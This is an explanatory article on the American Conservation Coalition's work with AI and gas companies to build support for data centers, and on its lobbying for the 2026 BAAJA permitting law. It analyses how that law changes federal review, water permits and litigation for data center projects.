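# The American Conservation Coalition and Its Support for AI Data Centers

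## The investigation and the group it describes

The American Conservation Coalition (ACC) is a US nonprofit that promotes environmental policy to mostly young conservatives. In *How a Republican Conservation Group Became a Data Center Booster*, published by the news site DeSmog on 13 November 2026, Miranda Green (2026) reported that ACC had spent the past year working with AI and gas companies to build support for the data centers that run AI. ACC and its sister organization had also lobbied for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which would make data centers easier to build. Green called the bill a possible "last-ditch effort" for developers, because opposition to data centers had just helped to flip several races in the midterm elections. Congress passed the bill with mostly Republican votes, and it became law on 3 December 2026. Heatmap, an energy and climate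 news site, points out that the bill could not have passed either chamber without Democrats.

### Data centers, permits and two kinds of nonprofit

A data center stores data and runs software for people and companies elsewhere. AI needs far more computing than most software, and an AI data center can use as much electricity as a city. Energy companies appear throughout Green's story because a boom in data centers requires more power plants, pipelines to supply gas to some of those plants, and high-voltage transmission lines to carry electricity over long distances.

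All of these need permits. For a data center alone, the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists air permits, water rights or a city's agreement to supply water, and possibly further approvals where the site affects protected species, wetlands or cultural resources. Cities and states make some of these decisions, and federal agencies make others. The most disputed federal step is review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it. An agency that has done the study properly may approve a project even if it would harm the environment. But opponents can sue, arguing that the study was inadequate, and the study and the lawsuit together can take years. In recommendations on AI's energy needs, the American Conservation Coalition (2025) put the average at four years for projects that require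 high-level review. "Permitting reform" means changes to the law that would shorten the reviews, the lawsuits or both.

Under US tax law, ACC is a 501(c)(3) charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may lobby only to a limited extent. Its sister organization, American Conservation Coalition Action (ACC Action), is a 501(c)(4) social welfare group, which may lobby freely but whose donors usually get no deduction. Neither kind of group usually has to name its donors publicly.

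### From a student's blog to a Washington lobby

Green dates ACC's launch to 2018, which is a year too late. Green's article links to a blog post from 26 July 2018 as a source for the group's early message, and in that post the American Conservation Coalition dates its founding to "one year ago today". The environmental news outlet Grist also gives 2017 in its January 2025 profile of the group. The error matters little, since both years fall in Donald Trump's first term.

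Benji Backer, a student at the University of Washington, founded the group. By the group's own account, he thought of starting a blog on conservative approaches to the environment during an entrepreneurship class after the 2016 election. A year later the blog had become an organization with 36 people in 20 states and chapters on 46 campuses. Of the 50 state chairs of the College Republicans, 38 had signed on to its Clean Energy Coalition. The group promoted free-market environmental solutions, without big government, to "conservatives disaffected by alarmist climate change rhetoric". Some of its early campaigns were small and local, such as petition drives about flooding and salmon, but its representatives also met 34 members of Congress in June 2018.

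Those meetings were hard to get. Stephen Perkins, now ACC's chief operating officer, told Grist that in the early days it was tough even to say "climate" in conservative spaces. ACC gained access gradually. In 2019 Andrew Wheeler, who headed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in Trump's first term, signed an agreement with ACC to involve young people in the agency's programs. In 2020 Backer and a colleague, Chris Barnard, went hiking in Utah with John Curtis, then a member of the House. Their conversation led Curtis to start the Conservative Climate Caucus, which had more than 80 members by 2025. Matthew Burgess, an environmental economist at the University of Wyoming, told Grist that ACC was "probably easily the single most important advocacy group" for whatever movement there had been on climate among Republicans.

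By the group's own counts, membership has grown very fast. Grist reports about 5,000 members in 2021. The American Conservation Coalition (2024) claimed 40,000 members in more than 100 branches at the end of 2023, and the figure was about 60,000 a year later. *ACC Reaches 100,000 Grassroots Members in 2025* (American Conservation Coalition, 2026) reported 100,000 at the end of 2025, after a year of nearly 500 events. The press release said the group had met a target set in 2023 a year early, although Perkins had told Grist that the goal was the end of 2025. Green's figure for November 2026 is roughly 150,000, which is thirtyfold growth in about five years if the numbers are right. Perkins described the members as mostly right-of-center college students and young professionals, found through outreach and advertising. The group's campus arm was at one point present at more than 200 schools.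 The group later dropped the separate campus label because more and more activists were joining after college, and some before it.

Backer stepped down as president in 2023 and has since founded another environmental group. Danielle Franz, then named Danielle Butcher, was chief operating officer in the first year and is now chief executive. Barnard is now president. He is also president of ACC Action, which describes its job as mobilizing young conservatives for "common-sense, limited-government energy and environmental policy". The two organizations share a press contact, Karly Matthews. They are legally separate, with separate limits on lobbying, but the same people speak for both, so it is reasonable for Green to treat their work together.

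The group also has a political action committee, which collects money for election campaigns. ACC PAC (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it raised about $785,000 and spent about $132,000 between 1 January and 3 June 2026. Unlike the two nonprofits, a political action committee has to identify its larger donors.

ACC was close to members of the second Trump administration before they took office. Barnard described Chris Wright to Grist as a "personal friend" of the group when Wright was about to become energy secretary. Wright then ran the oilfield services company Liberty Energy and had recently hosted a fundraiser for ACC. Doug Burgum, soon to be interior secretary, had led a town hall with Barnard while running for president in 2023. The American Conservation Coalition's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) called both nominees "ACC allies" and, in the same passage, mentioned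 that the group had sponsored the 2024 Republican convention. By January 2025 ACC's three main priorities were nuclear energy, permitting reform, and beating China through "all-of-the-above" energy production, a phrase that covers oil and gas as well as renewables. ACC's platform therefore already included two of the causes in Green's article, faster permits and more gas. Green dates the group's open support for data centers to the past year.

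### What DeSmog found

DeSmog investigates climate disinformation and lobbying by polluting industries. It keeps a database of people and organizations that it associates with such disinformation, and another on the network of political groups around the Koch family, industrialists who have long financed conservative causes. Its standing topics include "Science Denial" and "False Solutions". Green's article belongs to a series called "Tech vs Climate". Eleven months earlier, the site had run *Amazon Sponsors AI Energy Summit Featuring Climate Deniers* (2025), about a Washington event at which Wright called for a bipartisan permitting bill. DeSmog therefore comes to the subject as a critic of fossil fuel companies and, more recently, of technology companies. This shows in Green's description of the bill's backers as "a trifecta of overlapping special interest groups". That is a reason to set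 aside the adjectives and check the article's facts one at a time, as they rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

The events are the best documented. Green counts at least three "energy freedom" events since 2025 headlined by cabinet secretaries. The American Conservation Coalition's posted schedule for its Energy Freedom Tour, a series of campus events, lists exactly three such stops in the fall of 2025: Wright at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September, Burgum at Stanford in October and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins at Texas A&M in November. MIT News' *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright ’85 visits MIT* confirms the first visit and dates it to 29 September. Oklahoma State University's *Energy Freedom Tour launches with Secretary of Energy, industry leaders and students* (2025) reports that an executive of the turbine maker GE Vernova spoke first at MIT, and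 that Wright then talked on stage with Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, about reliable power in an economy driven by AI. Moniz served under Barack Obama, so the event was not a party rally. The American Conservation Coalition's *ACC & Hamm Institute Conclude 2025 Leg of Energy Freedom Tour* (2025) says that at Texas A&M, Rollins shared a panel with the chief executives of Devon Energy, an oil and gas producer, and Howard Energy, and with a manager from the nuclear developer Entra1.

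ACC ran the tour with the Hamm Institute for American Energy, a center at Oklahoma State University. The institute is named after Harold Hamm, the founder of the oil and gas producer Continental Resources, one of the four companies that Green names as funders of ACC. Hamm was to give the institute's welcome at a session on the role of gas in powering data centers, according to an agenda held by ToxicDocs, an online archive of industry documents. One stated aim of the session was to "support future deal flow". ACC announced the tour in April 2025 at the institute's Powering AI summit in Oklahoma City. A photograph in the American Conservation Coalition's *ACC Announces Energy Freedom Tour Alongside Cabinet Secretaries* (2025) shows Barnard in a row with Hamm, Wright, Rollins and the EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin. Continental and Devon were among the summit's presenting sponsors, according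 to Oklahoma State University. The institute also collected advice for Zeldin on how to meet AI's demand for energy, and ACC contributed the recommendations in which it complained of four-year reviews.

The American Conservation Coalition named technology and gas companies as participants in the later events. The gas producer Ascent Resources was keynote sponsor of the Ohio State stop in April 2026, and Google, the utility American Electric Power, the solar manufacturer First Solar and the nuclear start-up Oklo also took part (*ACC & Hamm Institute Kick Off 2026 Energy Freedom Tour at Ohio State*, 2026). Students there could also sign up for an energy jobs board. For the University of North Carolina stop nine days later, the coalition advertised appearances by executives from Duke Energy and Southern Company Gas, and by Emily Domenech, who runs the federal Permitting Council, which coordinates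 reviews of large projects.

ACC's second series, the Energy Imperatives Summit, is aimed at Washington rather than at students. ACC hosts it with the policy journal *American Affairs* and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. C3 News Magazine's *American Energy Dominance Is Imperative* reported that representatives of OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA were due at the first summit. Permitting reform was one of the three themes of the second, in June 2026. According to ACC's *ACC Co-Hosts 2026 Energy Imperatives Summit* (2026), the speakers there included the deputy energy secretary, the chair of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, members of Congress from both parties, and the chief executives of Devon, First Solar and the gas producer EQT.

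Green writes that ACC has "partnered with AI and gas companies to influence stakeholders". The part of this claim that anyone can check consists of sponsorships, panel seats and co-hosting by an institute named after an oilman. These arrangements are ordinary at policy conferences and careers fairs. They do let companies that need permits share a stage with officials who have a say over permits. Solar and nuclear companies also share that stage, but the phrase "AI and gas companies" leaves them out.

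Green next reports that the group published study guides on "energy dominance", the administration's term for high domestic production, and frameworks for policymakers on reforming transmission rules. The publications themselves are evidence of this work, which ACC and ACC Action do openly. In November 2025, for example, ACC Action (2025) issued recommendations to Congress for a permitting deal. Barnard said that lawmakers should clear the way for projects "from transmission lines and pipelines to geothermal wells and LNG export terminals" (LNG is liquefied natural gas), but did not list data centers.

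It is less clear how much was spent lobbying for BAAJA. Green reports that ACC and ACC Action together "most recently spent $300,000 lobbying to pass two federal bills", one of them BAAJA. Such figures usually come from the quarterly reports that organizations with their own lobbyists must file with Congress. These reports list the bills lobbied on but give only one total for the quarter. If Green's figure comes from them, it covers all of the organizations' lobbying in the quarters when the two bills were listed, and the amount spent on BAAJA could be much smaller. The timing also suggests this. ACC Action applauded BAAJA's introduction on 2 October 2026, two days after the third quarter ended, and fourth-quarter reports are not due until January 2027. Any quarterly report that was public when Green's article came out would cover, at most, the time when the bill was still being prepared.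 ACC Action did campaign for the bill. It released a coalition letter urging passage on 6 November and welcomed the Senate's vote to advance the bill three days later. It has also used professional lobbyists in the past, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by American Conservation Coalition Action* lists among them a former aide to two Republican speakers of the House who later worked in Trump's first White House.

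The second bill remains unidentified, as Green's summary of the finding names only BAAJA. The most likely candidate is the SPEED Act, a bill to change NEPA from Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat. The House passed it on 18 December 2025, and ACC Action (2025) applauded the same day, with Barnard calling it "one step closer to letting America build". But this praise is not evidence of disclosed lobbying on the bill, and ACC Action backs other bills too. Its *Legislative Priorities* page, which tracks its endorsements, has a "Let America Build" heading that also covers the Mining Regulatory Clarity Act, a bill on mining on public land.

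Green writes that ACC has acted with financial support from Amazon, Anthropic, ExxonMobil and Continental Resources, and from right-leaning nonprofits and foundations. Green describes the four companies as among those "with the most to gain from data center growth". Amazon builds data centers and rents out their computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, needs data centers to train and run them. ExxonMobil and Continental produce natural gas, which many power plants burn. In the sentence naming the four companies, Green gives no amounts, dates or purposes for their support, and does not separate gifts to the charity from gifts to ACC Action.

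Charities do not have to name their donors, so outsiders have little to check Green's list against except what ACC and the companies choose to publish. The American Conservation Coalition (2025) thanked nine sponsors of its 2025 Summit, a members' gathering in Tennessee. They included the reactor developers Oklo and The Nuclear Company, the conservative clean-energy group ClearPath and the Tennessee Wildlife Federation, but none of Green's four companies. Continental sponsored the Oklahoma City summit where ACC announced its tour, but that was the Hamm Institute's event. None of this contradicts Green, since a company can support a nonprofit for years without sponsoring its annual gathering. However, the evidence of support from all four companies, two in AI and two in oil and gas, rests on DeSmog's reporting.

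## What the new permitting law changes for a data center

Four senators introduced BAAJA on 30 September 2026, six weeks before Green's article came out. Two of them, the Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, chair the Senate's environment and energy committees. The other two, Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, are the top Democrats on those committees. The sponsors revised the bill before a procedural vote on 9 November, and the Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, according to *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) counted 46 Democrats among those in favor. Trump signed the bill on 3 December.

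The original bill, S. 5653, never passed. Instead, the Senate put its text into H.R. 2347, a House bill about the taxation of damages for sexual misconduct, and the House accepted the result unchanged. BAAJA is broader than the SPEED Act, the House's 2025 NEPA bill, because it also amends the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the National Historic Preservation Act. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a supporter's summary, describes the law as building on the SPEED Act and on the PERMIT Act, a House-passed bill about water permits.

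Critics objected to the pace as well as the content. A group of environmental and energy law scholars complained in a letter dated 13 November, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), that there had been no hearing, committee report or markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill. The sponsors' amendment was 494 pages long. Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, held up the final vote to press for further amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands. They failed, so companies can still propose to build data centers on public lands.

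### Whether a federal review happens at all

The law's effect on a data center depends first on whether the project has a "federal nexus", meaning that it needs federal land, federal money or a federal permit. If it does, NEPA applies when the agency's decision counts as a "major federal action". A data center built with private money on private land, away from wetlands and protected species, may have no federal nexus. Gas turbines on the site do not necessarily create one. They need air permits, but states issue most of these, and in 1974 Congress exempted Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA.

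BAAJA exempts more projects from NEPA by lengthening the list of exclusions from "major federal action", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). A summary of the sponsors' amendment, written by Democrats on the energy and environment committees (ENR and EPW), describes exclusions such as federally funded broadband in a right-of-way that an agency has already studied, and work to replace or retrofit wired communications lines, however much capacity it adds. Data centers depend on fiber-optic cable, so these exclusions may help some of them a little.

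A project that NEPA covers gets one of three levels of review. The lightest is a categorical exclusion, for kinds of work that normally have no significant effect. An environmental assessment is a short study of whether the effects might be significant. If they might be, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, the long study that developers complain about.

BAAJA makes the lightest level of review available to more projects. Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and NEPA*, cites examples from the Congressional Research Service: certain gas pipeline activities, geothermal tests, and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) adds reconductoring, which means putting better wires on an existing power line. Data centers are not among these examples. An agency may also combine two or more exclusions for one project, or rely on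 a state or tribal review instead of its own. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder objects that the bill sets no standard for the quality of those state and tribal reviews (Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*). The Congressional Research Service describes them as "functionally equivalent" to NEPA reviews, which is a standard, though a vague one.

### How long the review takes and what it covers

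In 2023, Congress gave agencies one year to complete an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement, but agencies could extend these deadlines. BAAJA adds what Bookbinder calls "stringent (and enforceable) internal agency deadlines". One of the sanctions bars the head of an agency from traveling outside their duty station if the agency cannot resolve a dispute or delay it caused. The committee Democrats made sure that this applies to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues wetland permits.

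Agencies must also submit their comments during the review, and they may reuse an earlier study of a similar project. Reuse could help companies that build nearly identical data centers in several places.

The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) describes NEPA as a procedure for considering "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects and says it does not mandate any particular outcome. This changes less than it might seem to, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) that an agency reviewing a railway did not have to study the oil drilling and refining the railway would serve. By the same reasoning, an agency reviewing a gas pipeline could probably leave out the data center the pipeline would supply, with or without BAAJA.

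### Water, wildlife and historic sites

A developer who fills a wetland needs a federal permit under the Clean Water Act. Section 401 of that act lets the affected state or tribe attach conditions to the permit, or block it by refusing to certify that the project meets water quality rules. States have had up to a year to decide. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that the new law shortens this to nine months for specified gas and transmission projects, and requires states to have "clear and convincing evidence" to refuse. The evidence rule is less certain, because the committee Democrats report that the amendment struck the same phrase from a different part of the bill, on revoked permits, and the article may have confused the two.

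The law also narrows the grounds for refusal. In a letter from 93 groups opposed to the bill, Waterkeeper Alliance (2026) warned that states and tribes could no longer consider fish passage, aquifer recharge, tribal cultural practices or the affordability of water. Aquifers and water bills are among the biggest concerns of people who live near data centers. The amendment did restore some of the states' power, letting them refuse incomplete applications and decide which conditions are necessary to protect water quality.

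Permits for discharging pollution into water will last ten years instead of five. This could save a data center that releases cooling water into a river one permit renewal, even if it is on private land, but it would not let construction start earlier. Nationwide permits, which cover whole categories of work affecting wetlands and streams so developers don't need an individual review, will also last ten years. Waterkeeper Alliance warned of new ones "potentially including data centers", but the Army Corps decides which categories to cover. The law also limits the period in which the EPA may declare a wetland off limits.

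If a project might harm a protected species, the permitting agency must consult federal wildlife officials. BAAJA shortens this consultation and ties it to the NEPA deadlines, so it should finish at the same time as the NEPA review. A state may take over the consultation, but under the amendment the developer can insist on the federal process. Historic sites have a separate review, and critics say the law reduces the role of Native American tribes in that review, according to *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (Geman, 2026).

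### Keeping a permit

Section 1401 restricts when an agency may revoke or reopen a permit it has issued. It was perhaps the most disputed section of the bill. Bookbinder argued in October that it would permanently lock in the terms of every permit, so that no later administration could make them more protective. The sponsors then softened it by allowing agencies to act on grounds of harm to human health or the environment, and by limiting the protection to projects that hold all the federal permits they need.

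The law scholars still called these "forever permits" in November, and wrote that the amendment had left the bill essentially intact. "Forever" seems too strong for the amended text, since an agency can act when it finds environmental harm. Courts will have to settle how much harm the agency must show. Seventeen state attorneys general also raised concerns about the section. C2ES Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (S. 5653)* (2026), a letter from a group that backed the bill, conceded that the attorneys general had asked "hard questions".

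The section also had support on the left. Geman describes protecting existing permits as a priority for renewable energy groups and for Democrats, who resented the Trump administration's obstacles to clean energy projects. The same protection covers a data center that gets federal permits from this administration and later faces a less friendly one, but it does nothing for a data center with no federal permit.

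Section 1402 also lets some developers claim money after a refusal. The original bill allowed this for an "improper" denial, but the amendment requires "bad faith", which is much harder to prove.

### Going to court

BAAJA cuts the deadline for suing over a NEPA review from six years to 150 days. NEPA sets no deadline itself, so the general six-year limit for lawsuits against the federal government in 28 U.S.C. 2401(a) applied. Some news reports incorrectly give the old deadline as five years.

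The 150-day deadline for lawsuits probably matters less than the size of the cut suggests, though Joule Post calls it "the sharpest single change in the law". Bookbinder, who thinks the bill "effectively repeals" NEPA, is not very worried about the deadline. Challengers already try to sue as fast as they can, and the new procedure lets them start with a one-page petition. The old window was already short for interstate gas pipelines, because the Natural Gas Act gives opponents 60 days to sue after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rules on a request for rehearing.

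The rule on who may sue could shut out more people, because a challenger must have raised the issue during the public comment period and must allege direct harm. Residents who first hear about a project when construction begins will therefore have no case under NEPA. The rule applies only to projects whose comment periods fall after 3 December 2026.

Most of these cases will now go straight to the federal appeals court for the region where the project stands. But according to the committee Democrats, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, will hear NEPA claims about any project under the Natural Gas Act or the Federal Power Act. Joule Post's statement that cases will no longer go to the D.C. Circuit is therefore wrong for gas pipelines.

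The biggest change limits what a court can do when a challenger wins. Until now, a court that found a serious flaw in a review could cancel the approval and stop construction. Under BAAJA, as Joule Post describes it, the court can only send the review back to the agency, and the developer may keep building while the agency corrects it. A court also cannot order a temporary halt solely because of a possible NEPA violation. *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, likewise describes limits on courts' power to halt projects that break "certain laws". Bookbinder argues that this makes whatever remains of NEPA unenforceable. That is close to right for a project that is built quickly, because a corrected study has little practical effect once the building is up. Opponents may still be able to stop a project under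 another statute, although BAAJA also changes the rules for lawsuits under the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act.

Supporters can point to the delays that lawsuits cause. Joule Post cites a review by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, of 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Joule Post also cites research by Resources for the Future, another think tank, on solar and wind projects that had gone through full impact statements. Those challenged in court took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the rest. Lawsuits may not explain the whole 15-month gap, since people tend to sue over projects that were going to be difficult anyway. Both sets of figures cover energy projects, so they indicate how much time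 a pipeline or a solar farm might save but are weak evidence about the data center itself.

### Two data centers compared

Suppose two developers apply for approval on 1 July 2027. One wants to build on private farmland and needs only a zoning change from the county. The other wants to build on federal land, where the access road would cross a wetland and a new interstate pipeline would bring gas for the power plant. In the table, the federal review takes four years under the old rules, which is the average ACC cites, and two years under BAAJA, on the generous assumption that the agency keeps to the limit set in 2023.

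| Step | Private land, county zoning only | Federal land, old rules | Federal land, under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approval | County vote, on the county's own schedule | 1 July 2031 | 1 July 2029 |
| State's Section 401 decision on the pipeline | None | By 1 July 2028 | By 1 April 2028 |
| Species consultation | None | On its own timetable | Alongside the NEPA review |
| Last day to sue over NEPA review of the site | No NEPA review | 1 July 2037 | 28 November 2029 |
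| If a court finds the review flawed | Does not arise | Court may stop construction | Construction continues |
| If a later administration objects | No federal permit to revoke | Agency may reopen permits under ordinary rules | Agency may reopen permits only on listed grounds |

BAAJA does not shorten the approval process for a developer building on private land. The county still decides on rezoning at its own pace, and neighbors can still challenge the rezoning in state court under state law. The Senate amendment contains no section on local zoning.

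The developer on federal land could get the main approval two years sooner, but only if the agency meets a deadline that agencies have often missed. Getting the state's water decision three months sooner would not speed up the project by itself, because the NEPA review takes longer. The protection from lawsuits is more dependable. By December 2029 nobody can bring a new NEPA lawsuit over the site, and a lawsuit filed in time would probably not stop the work. Lenders may well care more about this protection than about the review itself.

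### Is it a fast track?

Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) quotes a warning from Earthjustice, an environmental law group, that BAAJA would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout". Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript the article cites. Some supporters replied that the bill would not help data centers at all. Heatmap's reporters reject both positions, and the two examples suggest they are right.

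Little of the text deals specifically with data centers. Only one of the Senate amendment's 84 sections has "data center" in its heading, and it sets up an assistance program for local communities. Another provides for collecting data on "computational load entities", the bill's term for data centers, and a third deals with what they pay for the grid. The sections on pipelines, power lines, geothermal wells and dams take up far more of the text.

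How many data centers benefit directly depends on how many need a federal approval, and nobody seems to have published a count. As indirect evidence, Heatmap's reporters have followed disputes over data centers in hundreds of towns over the past year, which suggests that much of the resistance is local, and BAAJA does not apply to local decisions. Many projects are probably more like the farmland example than the one on federal land. The share that needs a federal approval may change if the administration opens more federal land to developers.

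A better argument for the "fast-track" label concerns electricity. Blum concedes that the text is not primarily about data centers but calls BAAJA "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running. Even the developer on farmland may be waiting for a pipeline or transmission line that needs federal permits, which BAAJA can speed up. The label is therefore accurate for data centers on federal land and for much of the energy supply that other data centers need, but not for the approval of an ordinary data center on private land. A county is as free to refuse one as it was in November.

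### What agencies still have to write

Much of the law depends on rules that do not exist yet. Every federal agency has until 1 June 2027, 180 days after signing, to revise its NEPA procedures. *BAAJA implementation* (Johansson, 2026) describes three further deadlines for the data and software that agencies use to track permits, the earliest on 1 February 2027, 60 days after signing. States get a transition period to define what counts as a complete application under Section 401. Geman expects new lobbying battles over transmission planning, what data centers pay for grid services, and the review of renewable energy projects. The agencies writing these rules answer to Trump. Whitehouse, a sponsor of the bill, has promised close oversight.

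The limits on NEPA lawsuits can take effect before any of this happens. According to Joule Post, the 150-day limit covers every lawsuit filed on or after 3 December 2026. If courts read the law that way, opponents had by then already lost the chance to sue over any approval issued before 6 July 2026.

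## The group's case for data centers and faster permits

ACC's own case for the law is mostly about electricity too. The group made it in advice to the EPA administrator in May 2025, in comments to FERC that November, in a 2026 report on the environmental impacts of data centers, and in statements to the press. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. The United States needs AI computing capacity for strategic reasons.
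2. Somebody will build that capacity, whether environmentalists like it or not.
3. A conservation group therefore does more good by influencing how companies build than by trying to stop them.
4. Slow permits hold up clean energy as well as dirty energy, so faster permits help the environment as well as data centers.

ACC states some of these steps openly and leaves others for the reader to infer.

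### Strategic need and "somewhere"

The American Conservation Coalition (ACC) makes its strategic claim most plainly in its *Response to Docket No. RM26-4-000* (2025), comments to FERC on a proposal for connecting very large electricity users to the interstate grid. ACC cited projections that electricity demand would rise 25% by 2030, partly because of AI. It accepted that households could end up paying for this, but argued that any solution must protect American competitiveness in "the AI race, which poses real national security threats". ACC also hopes AI will help solve the problem by speeding up permitting and rulemaking.

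The comments assert the security threat without explaining it, and they don't estimate how much computing the country needs to be safe. A data center that serves online advertising presumably matters less to security than one that serves the military, so someone can accept that AI is strategically important and still doubt that every proposed data center is.

Power the Future, an allied advocacy group that supports fossil fuels, is blunter than ACC in claiming that somebody will build the capacity anyway. It argues that computing infrastructure "has to be built somewhere" and that "every project blocked here is a project Beijing builds unimpeded".

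"Somewhere" could mean another American county or China, and each meaning supports a different part of ACC's argument. If a company turned away by one county builds in the next, the country loses no computing power and the environmental damage moves with the company. That is a good reason for conservationists to care how data centers are built, but it has nothing to do with China. If the project goes to China instead, the security argument applies, but the opponents have protected their river or farmland.

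Opponents can sometimes stop a project at a given site. Power the Future counts $98 billion of data center investment disrupted in the second quarter of 2025 and 11 projects withdrawn in Indiana. It also blames lawsuits for the loss of the $24.7 billion Prince William Digital Gateway. The second step depends on how much of this investment later went to another state, went abroad or was abandoned, which these figures don't measure.

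### What ACC asks of developers

ACC recommended in its 2026 report that data centers invest in clean American electricity from "innovative sources such as advanced nuclear, geothermal, and renewables + storage". Green quotes the passage, which does not mention gas.

*Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, scores the ways a data center can get electricity. ACC's list includes the highest-scoring options, provided that companies pay for new plants and don't just buy the output of old ones. The top score, +7.1, went to a data center that connects to the grid and pays for new nuclear or enhanced geothermal power, because it adds low-carbon capacity that nobody would otherwise build. Contracts covering all of a data center's demand with wind or solar power scored +4.7. An off-grid site scored +3.4 if it had more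 clean generation than it normally needed, plus batteries, and burned gas less than 5% of the time.

*The American Conservation Coalition Just Offered a Realistic Path Forward* (Bolt, 2026), published on the news site Townhall, presented ACC's advice on land to a conservative audience. It described the group's approach to rural America as "market-driven" and "farmland-friendly", and linked it with brownfields, which are former industrial sites that are often polluted. Reusing a brownfield can spare a farm, and the site may already have roads and power lines.

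Trout Unlimited (2026), which protects trout and salmon rivers, also prefers to see data centers built on brownfields and other disturbed land, but it sets ecological conditions. It wants them to avoid headwaters, wetlands, floodplains and the places where rain refills aquifers. For data centers already operating in its priority waters, it supports voluntary partnerships that bring measurable benefits to the watershed. These conditions are useful because an old factory site beside a river may be a poor place for a building that needs a lot of cooling water. Trout Unlimited's policy shows that a conservation group can try to influence data centers without campaigning for them.

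In its comments to FERC, the American Conservation Coalition (ACC) supported making large electricity users pay for all the network upgrades their connection requires, but only for upgrades they directly cause. Engineers who study a new connection often assume that the customer will draw its maximum power all the time. ACC wants them to account for on-site generation, batteries and promises to use less power when the grid is under strain, all of which would reduce the developer's bill.

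The group relied heavily on such promises. It cited an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing grid could serve about 126 gigawatts of new demand if large users cut their consumption by 1%, the equivalent of switching off for about 88 hours a year. These cuts are an alternative to some new construction and would need fewer permits, but ACC regards them as a stopgap and still wants more power plants and transmission lines.

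Other groups on the right give similar advice. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants data centers to "build, bring, or buy" their power, although it finds no evidence that they are currently a major cause of higher household electricity rates. In C3 News Magazine's *Big Tech should sell America on AI data centers*, Drew Bond of the conservative climate group C3 asks companies to earn public support by generating or offsetting the energy they use, investing in water stewardship, creating lasting jobs and avoiding excessive tax incentives.

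Taylor Budowich, president of the Innovation Council, goes further in *Here's the Conservative Playbook for Winning the AI Data-Center Debate* (Bolt, 2026). He says no one should break ground on a data center that takes from its community, and points to one in Oregon whose costs ended up on other customers' bills. But he opposes statewide and federal moratoriums because some towns want the investment. His favorite example is Quincy, Washington, where data center revenue is paying for schools and a hospital.

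### Why faster permits

The last step of the argument connects these points to BAAJA. Karly Matthews, ACC's vice president of communications, told Green that permitting reform was a chance to "unleash clean, firm energy projects, like nuclear and geothermal" ("firm" means available at any hour), along with transmission. She added that reform "should not mean a negation of all environmental standards", but that the country's "anti-building mindset" could not continue.

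Read literally, that assurance rules out very little, since a law could weaken most environmental standards without negating all of them. A more generous reading is that Congress can shorten NEPA's procedure without changing any pollution limit. This is a fair defense of BAAJA's NEPA sections, but it works less well for the changes to Section 401, which weaken states' control over their own waters.

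Matthews also left out gas, but in its advice to the EPA administrator, ACC called for "all forms of American energy", starting with natural gas. It saw renewables as intermittent but useful for supplying cheap power quickly at the data center itself. It also asked the administration to be technology-neutral, giving every energy source the same faster treatment.

The best evidence for this step concerns transmission. According to ACC, major lines can take a decade or more to win approval, and the grid must at least double in size by 2050. Wind farms have to be built where the wind is, while gas plants can often be built near their customers, so slow approval of long power lines probably hurts wind more than gas. Faster permitting also speeds up pipelines, so the net effect on emissions depends on what companies decide to build.

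ACC's argument about lawsuits is weaker. The group says agencies win about 80% of appellate cases and concludes that the challenges often do little for the environment. But a lawsuit that fails isn't necessarily frivolous, and by ACC's own figure, about one in five challenges succeeds. BAAJA's limit on court-ordered halts applies to those successful challenges. A concern about frivolous lawsuits would justify a short deadline or a quick way to dismiss weak claims, but not taking the remedy away from people who win.

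### Allies with other reasons

BAAJA attracted supporters who don't share ACC's priorities. The clean power industry wanted new transmission lines, which Blum explains wind and solar farms need to carry electricity from the windiest and sunniest places to cities. Jason Grumet, head of the American Clean Power Association, said after the bill passed that the country's energy future "bends toward clean power". Renewable energy companies also wanted the bill to protect their existing permits from the Trump administration, some of whose members ACC counts as allies.

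Labor union groups praised the bill as a way to get the country building again. Their members can work on pipelines or solar farms, so the jobs argument applies whichever gets built. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, supported the bill for a similar reason. Brendan Bechtel, who chairs its committee on regulation, complained of "our broken federal permitting system" and called the bill a turning point for building infrastructure faster. Bechtel also runs an engineering and construction company that could win some of the work.

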